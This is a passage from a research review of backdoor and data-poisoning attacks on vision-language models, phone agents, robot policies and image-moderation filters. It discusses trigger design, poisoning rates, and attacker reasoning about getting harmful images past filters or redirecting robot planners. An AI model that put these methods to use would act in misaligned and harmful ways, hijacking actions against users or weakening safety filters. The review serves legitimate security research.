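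Both descriptions of the method are accurate, but they define "clean label" differently. If a clean label is one that a human would call correct, Shadowcast qualifies, because a reviewer would find no mismatch between its pictures and captions. It does not qualify under NIST's definition, which requires that the attacker not control the labels. The first definition is more useful to someone inspecting a downloaded dataset, who sees only the finished pairs. NIST's definition matters more to a platform that writes its own captions for pictures submitted by users, because Shadowcast would not work there and CBV might.

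Counting Shadowcast as clean-label also makes CBV's advance look smaller, because the best earlier result in the captioning comparison becomes 58% instead of 15%. Shadowcast relies on matching features, so its performance casts some doubt on the idea that this method can't work on a VLM. Its rewritten captions may explain why it does better. Xu and colleagues warn that a caption that doesn't state the target concept clearly can greatly weaken the poison. In the formula above, stressing the concept increases the share of the caption that teaches the model what the attacker wants.

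Another likely reason is that the encoder did not change, so the feature collision survived the victim's training. In the main experiments by Xu and colleagues, the victim fine-tuned LLaVA's language model but not its vision encoder, as is common for VLMs. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can therefore compute in advance the features it will produce for each picture. Xu and colleagues report that the attack worked with as few as 50 poisoned examples alongside 3,500 clean ones, or about 1.4% of the total. It also worked when they computed the poison on a different VLM from the one they attacked.

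The same method can change how a model describes something as well as what it calls it. In what Xu and colleagues call a persuasion attack, the poisoned examples pair pictures of nutritious meals with accurate text explaining why they are healthy, and the trained model then describes junk food as nutritious. Human evaluators judged these false descriptions to be coherent.

Shadowcast, however, does not plant a backdoor in the sense of behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The model misreads unaltered pictures of the chosen subject, so anyone who tests it on engine warning lights can discover the fault. Such a test would not reveal a backdoor like CBV's.

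### Trigger words are easier to learn than trigger images

*BackdoorVLM* tested twelve attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, adding 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. Nearly all of the attacks were dirty-label, meaning they changed the response to what the attacker wanted. The benchmark used altered responses even with SIG, an image pattern designed for use with correct labels. The results therefore show how readily VLMs learn different kinds of trigger when the training responses are altered too.

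In attacks meant to make the model refuse an ordinary request, a trigger word or phrase in the instruction worked at least 99.9% of the time on both LLaVA and Qwen. A small patch in the image worked 0% of the time on LLaVA and 5% on Qwen. A faint second picture laid over the whole image worked 97% of the time on LLaVA and 64% on Qwen. Raising the poisoning rate to 5%, which the researchers tried only on LLaVA, increased the patch's success rate to 99%.

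Some of the attacks used a two-part trigger, a phrase in the instruction and a pattern in the image. For refusals, the phrase alone always or almost always activated the backdoor, and the image pattern alone never did. The model had learned only the easier cue. A clean-label attacker who changes only pictures has to rely on the image, which may help explain why CBV needs several per cent of the data.

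Replacing one object with another, in this case making the models call a car a banana, was the hardest goal in the benchmark, even with false labels. At 1% poisoning on LLaVA, trigger words succeeded in 53% to 73% of cases and the patch in 17%. The patch barely counts as a backdoor at that rate, because the poisoned model made the same mistake on 11% of pictures without it. At 5% poisoning, the three image triggers succeeded in 68% to 78% of cases.

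Those last figures are lower than the 86% that Guo and colleagues report for CBV on LLaVA at the same poisoning rate, even though CBV uses no false labels. Correct labels probably don't make an attack stronger. More likely, the two studies measured success differently and chose tasks of different difficulty. The benchmark counts a success only if "banana" replaces "car", whereas the CBV study counts any mention of a dog. Running CBV in the benchmark would give a fairer estimate of its strength, but nobody has done so yet.

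The benchmark included Shadowcast, which scored 0% on both models. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the dissimilarity between cars and bananas, since Shadowcast was designed to confuse similar things. Dissimilarity can't fully explain the result, because people and dogs are not very similar either, and Guo and colleagues measured 56% to 58% for that pair. They also poisoned 5% of the data, compared with 1% in the benchmark. The two results suggest that Shadowcast depends strongly on the pair of concepts and the amount of poison, so the 0% is weak evidence about clean-label attacks in general.

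### From captions to actions on a phone

Some VLMs operate a phone by reading screenshots. The user types an instruction, and the model returns an action, such as opening an app, with a sentence explaining it. In *Screen Hijack*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Robot Collapse*, adapted gradient matching to these agents. Their attack, which they call both GHOST and VIBMA, changes only the screenshots in the training data. It is meant to make the agent do something the user did not ask for, such as uploading a photograph or calling a contact, when a small mark or faint overlay appears on the screen.

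Each poisoned screenshot keeps its original instruction, action and explanation, so the labels are as correct as they were before the attack. As in earlier gradient matching, the attacker uses an example containing their chosen action only to compute the poison, and never adds that example to the dataset.

How correct the labels were depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues used two collections of Android screens, AITW and RICO. AITW has instructions that people wrote and actions from recorded use. RICO has neither, so the researchers had GPT-4 generate the instructions and inferred each action by matching the instruction to parts of the screen. On RICO, "clean-label" means only that the attacker left the labels alone, and a person might disagree with some of them. The attack worked on both collections, though somewhat less well on AITW.

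In the easiest version, the trigger set off a harmless but unwanted action, with success rates of 93% to 95% on RICO and 89% to 90% on AITW. Making the agent perform a sensitive action, such as a phone call that the user had explicitly refused, worked 83% to 88% of the time on RICO and 80% to 84% on AITW. The hardest version began with a question that called for no action, such as what was on the screen, and the agent carried out the attacker's action in 77% to 83% of cases on RICO and 72% to 75% on AITW.

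These rates are far above the 8% to 10% that Guo and colleagues measured for gradient matching in captioning. The attacker in *Screen Hijack* has two large advantages. First, the attacker has access to the same pretrained model that the victim will fine-tune. The attacker computes gradients through that model, which requires its parameters, although Wang and colleagues say at one point that the attack needs no access to the model's internals. Second, they poisoned 20% of the training data by default. At 10%, the lowest rate they tried, success in one test fell from 87% to 80%. A short command is also probably an easier target than a word inside a free-form caption.

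The attacks sometimes greatly reduced performance on clean inputs. An unpoisoned agent behaved correctly on 98% of clean inputs from RICO and 93% from AITW. The easiest attack lowered these figures by at most about five percentage points. The hardest lowered the AITW figure to between 69% and 72%, a drop of more than 20 points that an owner would probably notice in routine tests. Wang and colleagues describe clean performance as well preserved, but this is true only of the simpler attacks.

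The experiments also used about 1,500 screenshots collected from six real apps or app categories, including WhatsApp, Google Maps and Amazon. Averaged across the apps, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the trigger, while correct behaviour on clean screens fell from 98% to between 91% and 95%. The model chose each action based on a screenshot and a typed instruction. Its actions were discrete, named commands, unlike most robot movements.

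## Could it change what a robot does?

A phone agent chooses from a short list of commands, so a backdoor that changes a single choice can make it place a call. A robot arm makes a long series of small movements, each of which changes the next camera image. A backdoor that works on a caption might stop working before the arm has done anything significant, or one bad movement might be enough to ruin the task.

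Nobody appears to have published a clean-label backdoor test on a VLM that plans from robot video, or on a VLA. The closest experiment with correct labels used a small network that drives a car in a video game. Attacks on robot arms have worked, sometimes on real hardware, but the attackers changed the recorded actions, controlled the training or inserted a model of their own.

### What makes a demonstration's label correct

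A demonstration has a correct label if the robot made the recorded movements and they suit the scene and the instruction. For the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", an attacker could overwrite the recorded arm positions with random numbers, or could attach the instruction to a real recording of the arm putting a cup on the plate. Both are dirty-label attacks. Someone who replayed the runs would see the arm flail in the first case and pick up the wrong object in the second. A clean-label attacker changes only what the camera frames show and leaves the movements and the instruction alone.

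A photograph of a bird has one correct label, but the action recorded for a frame of a robot demonstration is often only one of several correct ones. The person steering the arm might reach for a mug from the left or the right, or wait a moment before closing the gripper.

Suppose the frames in which a demonstrator closed the gripper also contained a small sticker. Closing was the right action each time because the gripper was around the object. A model that learned to close the gripper whenever the sticker was in view would fit those frames perfectly. If someone later put the sticker in view at the wrong moment, the gripper might close on nothing or on someone's hand.

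### Cues that nobody planted

Robot policies pick up accidental cues like this from unpoisoned data. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a real arm take a book off a shelf. The right motion was a horizontal pull if nothing lay on the book and a vertical one if another book was stacked on top. The demonstrations all succeeded and were split equally between the two motions, but each motion occurred more often against a different background colour. In tests against the white background, which mostly went with horizontal pulls, the policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally when another book lay on top, and that book fell.

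Agia and colleagues then estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to the failures, discarded the worst ones and retrained the policy, which raised its success rate to 84%. The discarded demonstrations were mostly horizontal pulls against a white background, which supports the view that the colour had become a cue. If someone had arranged the coincidence, it would have been a clean-label attack with the background as its trigger. But a background fills much of the picture and this one appeared in a large share of the data, so the result doesn't show that a small, rare trigger would work.

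Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found a similar effect in a VLA. They fine-tuned π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets, on two sets of demonstrations from a real arm, each showing a different task from a different camera position. When they asked for the second task from the first camera position, the arm often carried out the first task instead. It followed the instruction in only 20% of these mismatched tests. Adding demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both positions, raised this to 75%.

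They also worked out how closely camera position and task go together when a dataset combines two collections that have nothing in common. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each fully determines the other, the strength of the link is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and camera positions within the two collections, measured in bits. With one task and one position in each collection, $C$ is 0 and the strength is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each, $C$ is 8 and the strength falls to a third. More varied recordings therefore weaken accidental cues. A deliberate trigger could score low on this measure and still be dangerous. It appears in few frames, so its overall correlation with the actions is small, but in those frames it always goes with the same action.

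The π0 result is weaker evidence for an attack than it may look. Camera position and task coincided in every demonstration, so the model could fit the data without using the instruction. If a poisoner alters only a few per cent of the frames, the model still has to use the instruction to tell tasks apart in the rest. Once it has learned to do that, the trigger does little to help it fit the data. Lighting can also become a cue, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), but lighting, like camera position, affects whole recordings.

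### A clean-label attack on a driving policy

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, by Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), describes what they believe to be the first clean-label backdoor attacks on behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions. Their policy played Car Racing, a simple video game. It took a small picture of the track as input and chose one of five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from a program that had already learned the game by trial and error. The attack added a small patch to some of the frames in which this program accelerated, without changing any of the recorded actions.

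The attack poisoned 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all frames. Averaged over ten training runs, the policy then accelerated on 96% of triggered frames when the patch was plain red. With a patch of fixed random noise, which is harder to spot, it accelerated on 80%. It also accelerated on 31% of frames with no patch, because accelerating is often the right thing to do, so the patch accounts for only part of the 96% and 80% rates.

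The policy's average score without the trigger was 839 with red-patch poisoning and 837 with noise, compared with 841 for no patch, so an owner who judged the policy by its score would have noticed nothing. The score fell sharply only when more than 70–80% of the acceleration frames carried the patch, and it collapsed when all of them did. Kalra and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the policy had never seen acceleration without the patch, so it did not accelerate when the patch was absent. Turner and colleagues saw much the same thing when they poisoned every image in a category.

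The success of such a crude attack is surprising, because a plain trigger did so little on correctly labelled photographs. However, a driving frame determines the correct action less fully than a photograph determines its label. The reported percentages imply that the program accelerated in about 46% of frames, and on many stretches of track doing nothing would have worked as well. The patch therefore supplied information about the action that the rest of the picture did not. In the toy model of the dog classifier, this is like starting with evidence of 0.5 instead of 1, which leaves room for the trigger to improve the prediction even though nobody has made the object harder to recognise.

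Kalra and colleagues found some support for this. Certain patch sizes slightly raised the policy's ordinary score, and the researchers suggest that the patch made the policy less hesitant to accelerate. If the attack worked because of ambiguity, robot demonstrations may be easier than photographs to poison with correct labels, since a person steering an arm usually has several reasonable next moves.

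Controlling one action does not necessarily make the car crash. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker to show the trigger 100 times during a run. Showing the red patch at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight does no harm and the policy can correct itself on the next frame. They then showed the trigger when the policy had low entropy, meaning that it put most of its probability on one action, and that action was not accelerating. This could happen in a sharp bend where the car had to turn left. The average score fell to −4,732, although it varied greatly from run to run. With the noise patch, the same method lowered the score from 858 to 577.

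This kind of timing is unrealistic for a robot arm because the attacker has to see the policy's probabilities at every step and insert the patch into single frames of the camera feed. An object on a table can't appear and disappear from one frame to the next.

The policy also differs greatly from a VLM. It is a small network with six main layers, trained from scratch on one game, and it receives no instruction. It chooses among five actions, whereas the VLAs in *BadVLA* output seven numbers for the arm's shift, rotation and grip. Almost half of its training frames shared the target action, and any single arm movement is unlikely to be as common. Some of these differences could make a VLA easier to attack, since in the *Checkerboard* experiments pretrained networks were easier to poison than networks trained from scratch. The study shows that correctly labelled demonstrations can plant a backdoor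 in a policy, but its success rates do not apply to a VLA.

### Attacks on robot arms that relax the conditions

*BadVLA* (2025) leaves the action labels unchanged but assumes the attacker controls training, as a company that trains models for customers would. The attacker first adjusts the part of the VLA that processes images so that adding the trigger to a picture moves its features far from those of the original, while pictures without the trigger keep their usual features. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, so it learns to act only on ordinary features. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives features unlike any in its training and produces meaningless movements.

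The tests used versions of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The backdoored models succeeded in at least 93% of trials without the trigger and at most 5% with it. Unmodified models still succeeded at least 93% of the time with the trigger in view, so the object itself was not what made the robot fail. *BadVLA* combines these figures into one attack success rate:

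$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the backdoored model's task success rate and $\hat{S}$ is the unmodified model's. On the longest tasks, with a block of pixels as the trigger, the backdoored model succeeded 95% of the time without the trigger and 0% with it. The unmodified model succeeded 96.7% of the time. These figures give an attack success rate of 98.2%, which counts any task failure as a success for the attacker, who does not choose what the robot does.

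*BadVLA* also tried ordinary data poisoning, pairing triggered pictures with random actions. The models failed every task, with or without the trigger, so they scored 0% on the combined measure. This is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that older poisoning methods do not suit VLAs, because random actions are about the most disruptive labels an attacker could pick. Later work has planted backdoors with false demonstrations without ruining the model. The experiment also did not test poisoned data with correct labels.

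*Robot Collapse*, by Wang and colleagues, presents an attack called TrojanRobot, which inserts a module into the robot's system. In the basic version, the module is a small VLM that receives the planner's list of objects and normally passes it on unchanged. If a particular everyday object is on the table, the module reorders the list, and the arm handles things in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues trained it on pictures whose answers they had altered, so even the module's own training was dirty-label. Three later versions instead use a large off-the-shelf VLM with hidden written instructions and no additional training.

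In tests on a real UR3e arm with 18 everyday tasks, the basic version of the attack succeeded 17% of the time, and the later versions 35%, 56% and 44%. In simulation, the basic version succeeded 58% of the time and the later versions 86–90%. Part of the gap comes from the robot, which completed 59% of its tasks on the real arm without any attack, compared with 82% in simulation. The simulated robots also ran different software. Even so, the drop is a reason to be careful with attack rates from simulators. On the real arm, the version that makes the robot handle an object of the attacker's choice succeeded between 0% and 83% of the time, depending on which vision model the robot used.

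*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its backdoor makes the arm carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker, such as putting a cup on a plate when the instruction was to move a bowl. The poisoned demonstrations show the attacker's task under the original instruction, so their labels are wrong. The attacker also has full access to the model and controls its training. The attacker first uses the model to tune the trigger object's appearance and placement, then keeps the updates from clean and poisoned demonstrations separate so that the many clean ones don't outweigh the few poisoned ones.

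With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered trials on one VLA and one set of LIBERO tasks. Across four VLAs and four sets of tasks, the average was 78.2%, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack under the same conditions. The 86.4% fell to 20.4% without trigger tuning, and to 68.8% with a tuned trigger but ordinary joint training. In the latter case, success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 89.2%. Tuning the trigger therefore mattered more than the special training. An attacker who could only supply data might still get much of the effect if they had a copy of the model, but these experiments all used false labels.

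Huang and colleagues also tested a real arm, training one policy on 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger, an extra blue cup, on the table, the arm put that cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials. It failed its proper task in 72 of those trials, but the backdoor did not cause all of the failures. Without the cup, the arm still failed in 32 of 80 trials and completed the task in the other 48, close to the number of successful attacks. The tasks differ in difficulty, but the figures suggest that the arm's errors in handling objects limited the attack about as much as any weakness in the backdoor.

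Other attacks also rely on false demonstrations. *GoBA*, an earlier attack that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, redirects the arm to a different object. *TMT* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors while a robot is running, includes a real example in which an arm should put a carrot in a pot but picks up a knife when an eggplant is on the table. *TrapVLA* (2026) trains a model on actions that produce a particular kind of failure, and *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) ties a trigger word to one fixed arm position.

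### What the closed loop does to a backdoor

A robot policy works in a closed loop, because its movements change the pictures it receives next. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies doctored instructions, not backdoors, but its description of the loop applies to both. An altered input changes the robot's next action and the situations it faces later.

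Whether this helps an attacker depends on the goal, because causing a failure is much easier than directing a whole task. Suppose a task takes ten decisions and the trigger works on each one independently with a probability of 90%. An attacker who wants to direct the whole task needs the trigger to work on all ten, which happens only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). If one wrong decision is enough to spoil the task, a trigger that works on each decision just 20% of the time causes a failure in 89% of runs ($1-0.8^{10}$). Real decisions are not independent, and Car Racing shows that a policy can recover from many wrong ones.

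Huang and colleagues measured this difference by splitting the attacker's task into five stages: approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stable on the plate. Under every attack they tested, the arm nearly always approached the wrong object. *GoBA*'s success rate then fell by 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing. The rate for another earlier attack, *BackdoorVLA-VT*, fell by 45 points between releasing the object and leaving it stable. With *GoBA*, the arm failed its proper task in 94% of triggered trials but finished the attacker's task in only 8%. Judged by failures alone, *GoBA* would look almost as strong as the new attack, which caused failure in 96% of trials and finished the attacker's task in 86%.

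Compounding errors help an attacker who only wants the robot to fail. A cloned policy learns from states that the demonstrator visited. After a bad movement, the arm may be in a position that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is less reliable and can take it further off course. This can happen even if the backdoor does not stay active. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the arm's starting position, which the arm leaves as soon as it moves. That attack aims to disrupt the task, not to make the robot perform a particular one.

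A visual trigger is less reliable when the camera's view changes. The arm can block it, and its shape and lighting change with the camera angle. In *Robot Collapse*, the basic module gave the attacker's answer on about 42% of triggered pictures taken at angles of up to 30 degrees. The rate fell to 25% between 45 and 60 degrees, and to zero between 60 and 75. Using a different camera from the one used for the training pictures also weakened the effect. Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making the trigger the object that the arm picks up, so it moves with the gripper.

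A clean-label attacker can't teach the robot a new harmful sequence, because no correctly labelled demonstration contains one. They can only make the robot perform a behaviour from the dataset at the wrong time. For a single movement, this may be enough. Opening the gripper, for example, is correct at the end of every placement but harmful halfway through carrying a glass. If the trigger stayed on the table throughout, though, the gripper might never close on anything, and the robot would appear broken.

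To redirect a whole task, an attacker would need a dataset that already includes the attacker's task as a legitimate one. Once the arm started that task, the camera images could help keep it going. If a trigger made the arm pick up a knife when the instruction named a cup, the next frames would resemble those in legitimate demonstrations where the arm correctly carried a knife to the tray. The π0 experiment makes this somewhat plausible, because an accidental visual cue led the arm to carry out the wrong task. But the instruction would still name the cup at every decision, and nobody has measured whether the arm would follow the images or the instruction when only a small share of the demonstrations contains the trigger.

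### A planner may be easier to redirect than a VLA

A planner makes fewer decisions than a VLA, and each one covers more of the task. A backdoor that changes "cup" to "knife" in a written step has to do so only once, because the software below the planner then carries out the altered step. The backdoor doesn't have to keep the robot's trajectory on course through the stages where *GoBA* and *BackdoorVLA-VT* failed.

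Changing one word is also closer to what clean-label attacks have already achieved. Guo and colleagues made captioning models write "dog" when describing people, without altering any captions, and the *Screen Hijack* attack produced unwanted phone commands from correctly labelled screenshots. A step in a plan is short text about objects in a picture, much like a caption or a command. A VLA's output, a series of movements each given as seven numbers, resembles neither, so the existing evidence gives more reason to worry about planners than about VLAs. This is an inference from other kinds of output, and two features of robot planning count against it.

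The first is the use of video. A planner that receives many frames has more information than a captioning model given one photograph, and the trigger may be visible in only some of those frames. The planner also rechecks the scene after each subtask. If the trigger is out of view by then, the planner could detect that the gripper holds a knife and write a correct step, but if it is still visible, the check could confirm the mistake.

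The second is the instruction, which normally names the object. A planner asked to move the cup can copy "cup" from the request, whereas a captioning model can get the word "person" only from the picture and has no other source to correct a misreading. A backdoor would have a better chance with a vague instruction such as "clear the table", where the planner has to choose the objects and their order from the picture. Correctly labelled plans for such tasks may list the objects in several orders, and the same kind of ambiguity probably helped the attack on the driving policy.

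*BEAT* (2025) is the closest test of a backdoored planner. It used ordinary objects as triggers for VLM-based agents that plan actions from what they see in a simulated or physical environment. When the trigger object came into view, the agent switched to the attacker's multi-step plan and kept to it, with success rates of up to 80%. The backdoor also worked when the object was in places that the training data had not covered. These results suggest that changing views are not a serious obstacle if the attacker trains for them. *BEAT* did so by teaching the model to prefer different responses to matched scenes with and without the trigger, but a clean-label attacker could not use this method because it requires attacker-written responses and control over how the model is trained.

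## Could it make an image filter miss toxic content?

A moderation model usually judges each picture only once, whereas a planner rechecks the scene while the robot works, so a backdoor in the filter has to work only once for a harmful upload to go online. None of the clean-label studies described so far tested an image-moderation model, although Guo and colleagues named moderation as a possible target for CBV. Two published attacks target moderation, but one appears to have used false labels and the other did not alter the training data. The claim that correctly labelled pictures could plant a backdoor in such a filter is therefore inferred, mostly from results on classifiers.

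### What current moderation models produce

Developers usually build a moderation VLM by fine-tuning a general one on pictures paired with verdicts. Google fine-tuned ShieldGemma 2 from Gemma 3, a general VLM with 4 billion parameters. It takes a picture and one written policy, and its answer must begin with "Yes" if the picture violates the policy or "No" if it doesn't. The three default policies ban sexually explicit images, gory violence, and content that encourages dangerous acts such as building explosives. The *ShieldGemma model card* describes the normal output as the probabilities of those two words, which a platform can compare with its own threshold.

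The technical report *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) lists 120,000 training images from the web and about 10,000 computer-generated ones per policy. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, supplied the labels, which replaced most human labelling.

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) instead had human annotators rate each picture, using images from a research database and web searches. The dataset has 5,466 examples in nine categories, including hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty, plus a tenth for pictures that raise no concern. LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short explanation.

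Llama Guard 4 classifies exchanges with a chatbot, which can include several images. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the codes of any hazard categories the content violates. One of the fourteen categories applies only to text. Much of the model's image training data came from its predecessor. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, that data was labeled partly by humans and partly by a large language model. A newer filter, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), builds on the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as ShieldGemma 2 and accepts a platform's own policies.

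A platform could run one of these models on every upload before publishing it. Google also recommends ShieldGemma 2 for checking images that enter a VLM or come out of an image generator. However, few platforms have rules that match the three default policies. A marketplace that wants to ban advertisements for weapons, for example, could describe this rule in the prompt. But Google warns that the model is highly sensitive to a policy's wording and has fine-tuned it only for the default three. The marketplace could instead collect and label pictures of advertisements and fine-tune the model further on them. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page presents such fine-tuning as an advantage of the model, but this is the step at which a poisoned dataset would introduce the backdoor.

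### Harmful pictures passed, harmless pictures blocked

A harmful picture that gets past a filter harms whoever comes across it, and often the people it shows. If the filter blocks a harmless picture instead, the user loses their post or has their request refused, and trusts the platform less. People are also more likely to notice wrongful blocking, because the blocked user can complain and a human reviewer may look at the flagged picture. A picture that the filter wrongly passes may never reach a reviewer unless a viewer reports it.

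In a clean-label attack, the verdict the attacker wants must be the correct label for every poisoned picture. To make the filter pass harmful pictures, the attacker therefore poisons harmless ones labeled "allowed", which are easy to find. To make it block harmless pictures, the attacker has to poison pictures that break the policy and are labeled "violates". These are harder to collect, and some are illegal to possess.

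A backdoor for blocking images also needs the trigger to appear in other people's pictures. An attacker could try to get users to share marked images, or could choose a trigger that certain users already display, such as a flag. The filter would then censor those users while working normally for everyone else. Nobody has shown this in a moderation VLM, but the robot that relied on a background colour suggests that a filter could learn a milder version by accident if a flag appeared mostly in violent pictures in its training data.

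### False alarms from altered inputs

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) caused false alarms in already trained moderation models by making small pixel changes to photographs of everyday scenes. The altered pictures are adversarial examples. The researchers didn't change the training data, and the models contain no backdoor. In their scenario, an attacker such as a rival company publishes the pictures online. When people download them and upload them to an image editor, for instance, the service refuses their requests.

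The tests covered four models, including LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision, and used photographs from two public collections. The models flagged almost none of the originals. With the larger of two limits on pixel changes, they flagged 76% to 86% of the altered versions when paired with realistic user requests. Shi and colleagues could also target a particular category, such as violent crime or sexual content, and the models put 77% to 81% of the pictures in that category. A user could then have their request refused and also be penalised for a supposed serious violation.

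The attacker needs full access to the model, which is realistic for models that anyone can download. But pictures that fooled one model fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the vision encoders. Compressing the pictures gave little protection, lowering the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78% to 71% at the smaller pixel limit. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence is example pictures and a computed similarity score, not tests on viewers.

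### Meme Trojan

The earlier attack was meant to cause the opposite failure, making a detector classify hateful memes as "non-hateful" whenever they contained the trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Meme Trojan*, first released in December 2024, and believe it was the first backdoor attack on detectors of hateful memes. These detectors process both a meme's picture and its few words, because either can be harmless without the other.

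Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Robot Collapse* and *Screen Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the training data in three public datasets. They tested six detectors, mostly older models that combine image and text features and choose between two classes. In one set of tests, someone typed in each meme's words by hand, and in the other, software read the words from the picture, as it would on a platform that checks uploads automatically.

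| Collection | Attack success, words typed by hand | Attack success, words read by software | Accuracy on clean memes, words read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBHM (Facebook) | 93–100% | 83–97% | 60–65% |
| MAMI (Reddit) | 90–97% | 48–55% | 69–72% |
| HarMeme (Twitter) | 83–99% | 56–67% | 80–87% |

Success rates fell in the automatic tests because the software often missed the trigger when it read the text. The text mattered more than the rest of the picture. In a separate comparison on the Facebook collection, a trigger in the text alone succeeded at least 96% of the time, and one in the image alone succeeded 66% to 82% of the time. *BackdoorVLM* found that trigger words were also more effective in larger models. For memes, this helps an attacker who controls only the picture, because the words are part of it.

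The main results compare backdoored detectors only with each other. Without an unpoisoned detector for comparison, they don't show how much the attack reduced accuracy or how often a detector would have passed the same hateful memes anyway. The second question matters because a detector that gets more than a third of the Facebook memes wrong probably misses many hateful ones.

The same problem would affect an attack on a current VLM. In Meta's tests on chatbot replies to prompts with one image, Llama Guard 4 caught only 41% of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable replies. If an attacker got 80% of violations past such a filter, 59% of all violations would have passed without the attack. A fair test would count only violations that the filter catches without the trigger.

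Wang and colleagues do not state whether they changed the labels, but their method implies that they did. They picked memes at random from training sets that contained many hateful ones and trained the detectors to answer "non-hateful" when the trigger was present. *Meme Trojan* is therefore evidence that poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a moderation model, but not that the attack works with correctly labelled data.

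### Why a verdict may be easier to poison than a caption

A captioning model has to learn every word of a caption, whereas a moderation verdict can be a single word. ShieldGemma 2 computes its score from only two quantities:

$$s=\frac{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}/T}+e^{L_{\text{No}}/T}+2\alpha}$$

Here $L_{\text{Yes}}$ and $L_{\text{No}}$ are the model's log probabilities for the two words. The constant $T$ controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between them, and $\alpha$ pulls the score towards 0.5. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

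Suppose a violent picture scores 0.9 and the platform blocks everything above 0.5. In the simple case, the score depends only on the difference between $L_{\text{Yes}}$ and $L_{\text{No}}$. At a score of 0.9, $L_{\text{Yes}}$ is higher by about 2.2, and the trigger has to remove that gap. If the platform blocks everything above 0.3 instead, the trigger has to reduce the difference by about 3.0. A lower threshold makes the attack harder, but it also blocks more harmless pictures.

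LlavaGuard's explanation would not necessarily stop the attack either. If the model writes its output in the order Helff and colleagues list, the rating comes before the category and the explanation, so a false rating would influence the explanation, but the explanation would not influence the rating. The explanation might contradict the picture, which could alert a person who read it, but software that acts only on the rating would not use it.

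A moderation model resembles the classifiers in earlier clean-label experiments. Saha and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned images when their classifier had two categories than when it had 1,000. A yes-or-no filter is closer to the two-category case, although those classifiers were much smaller and the victim retrained only the last layer.

The attacker can usually alter only pictures from the target category, but that restriction also matters less here because the target category, "safe", is large. It makes up 59% of the examples in LlavaGuard's dataset. Poisoning 1% of the 4,571 training examples would require altering about 46 pictures, which is less than 2% of the safe ones if the training portion has the same share of safe examples as the full dataset.

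### Why it may be harder

Unlike the label "dog", which requires a dog in the picture, the label "allowed" requires only that the picture contain nothing forbidden. Suppose the filter adds up evidence of a violation. An ordinary garden photograph provides none, so learning the trigger from it helps the filter as little as learning it from unaltered dogs helped the toy classifier. To learn that the trigger outweighs evidence of violence, the filter needs training pictures that contain such evidence, at least in its own feature space, but are still correctly labelled "allowed".

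Shi and colleagues altered photographs so that a model's encoder places them close to harmful pictures, though people would still call them harmless. No one has tested whether a filter trained on pictures like these would acquire a backdoor. Training might instead teach the filter to ignore the pixel changes, which would make it more robust.

Harmful content is also far more varied than "person" or "car". Blood, pornography and racist symbols have little in common visually, and a trigger that gets one past a filter may not work for another. ShieldGemma 2 checks images against each policy separately, so an attacker might have to poison the data for every policy they targeted. But the variety may matter less than it appears to. Shi and colleagues had a success rate of 38% when they targeted a single harmful picture and 82% when they targeted 50 different ones together, apparently because harmful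 pictures share some features that the model uses across categories. An attacker who wanted to get only one kind of picture past the filter would not face this problem.

An outsider may also have no way to download a dataset of violating pictures, alter it and republish it. Platforms have legal and ethical reasons to keep such pictures private, and Google removed child sexual abuse material from ShieldGemma 2's training data. Harmless pictures are less protected, and those are the ones an attacker would alter if the target verdict were "allowed". *ShieldGemma 2* and *LlavaGuard* both describe training sets that include pictures from the web, to which the developers added their own verdicts. An attacker who had altered one of those pictures would have controlled the image but not the label, as in NIST's definition of a clean-label attack.

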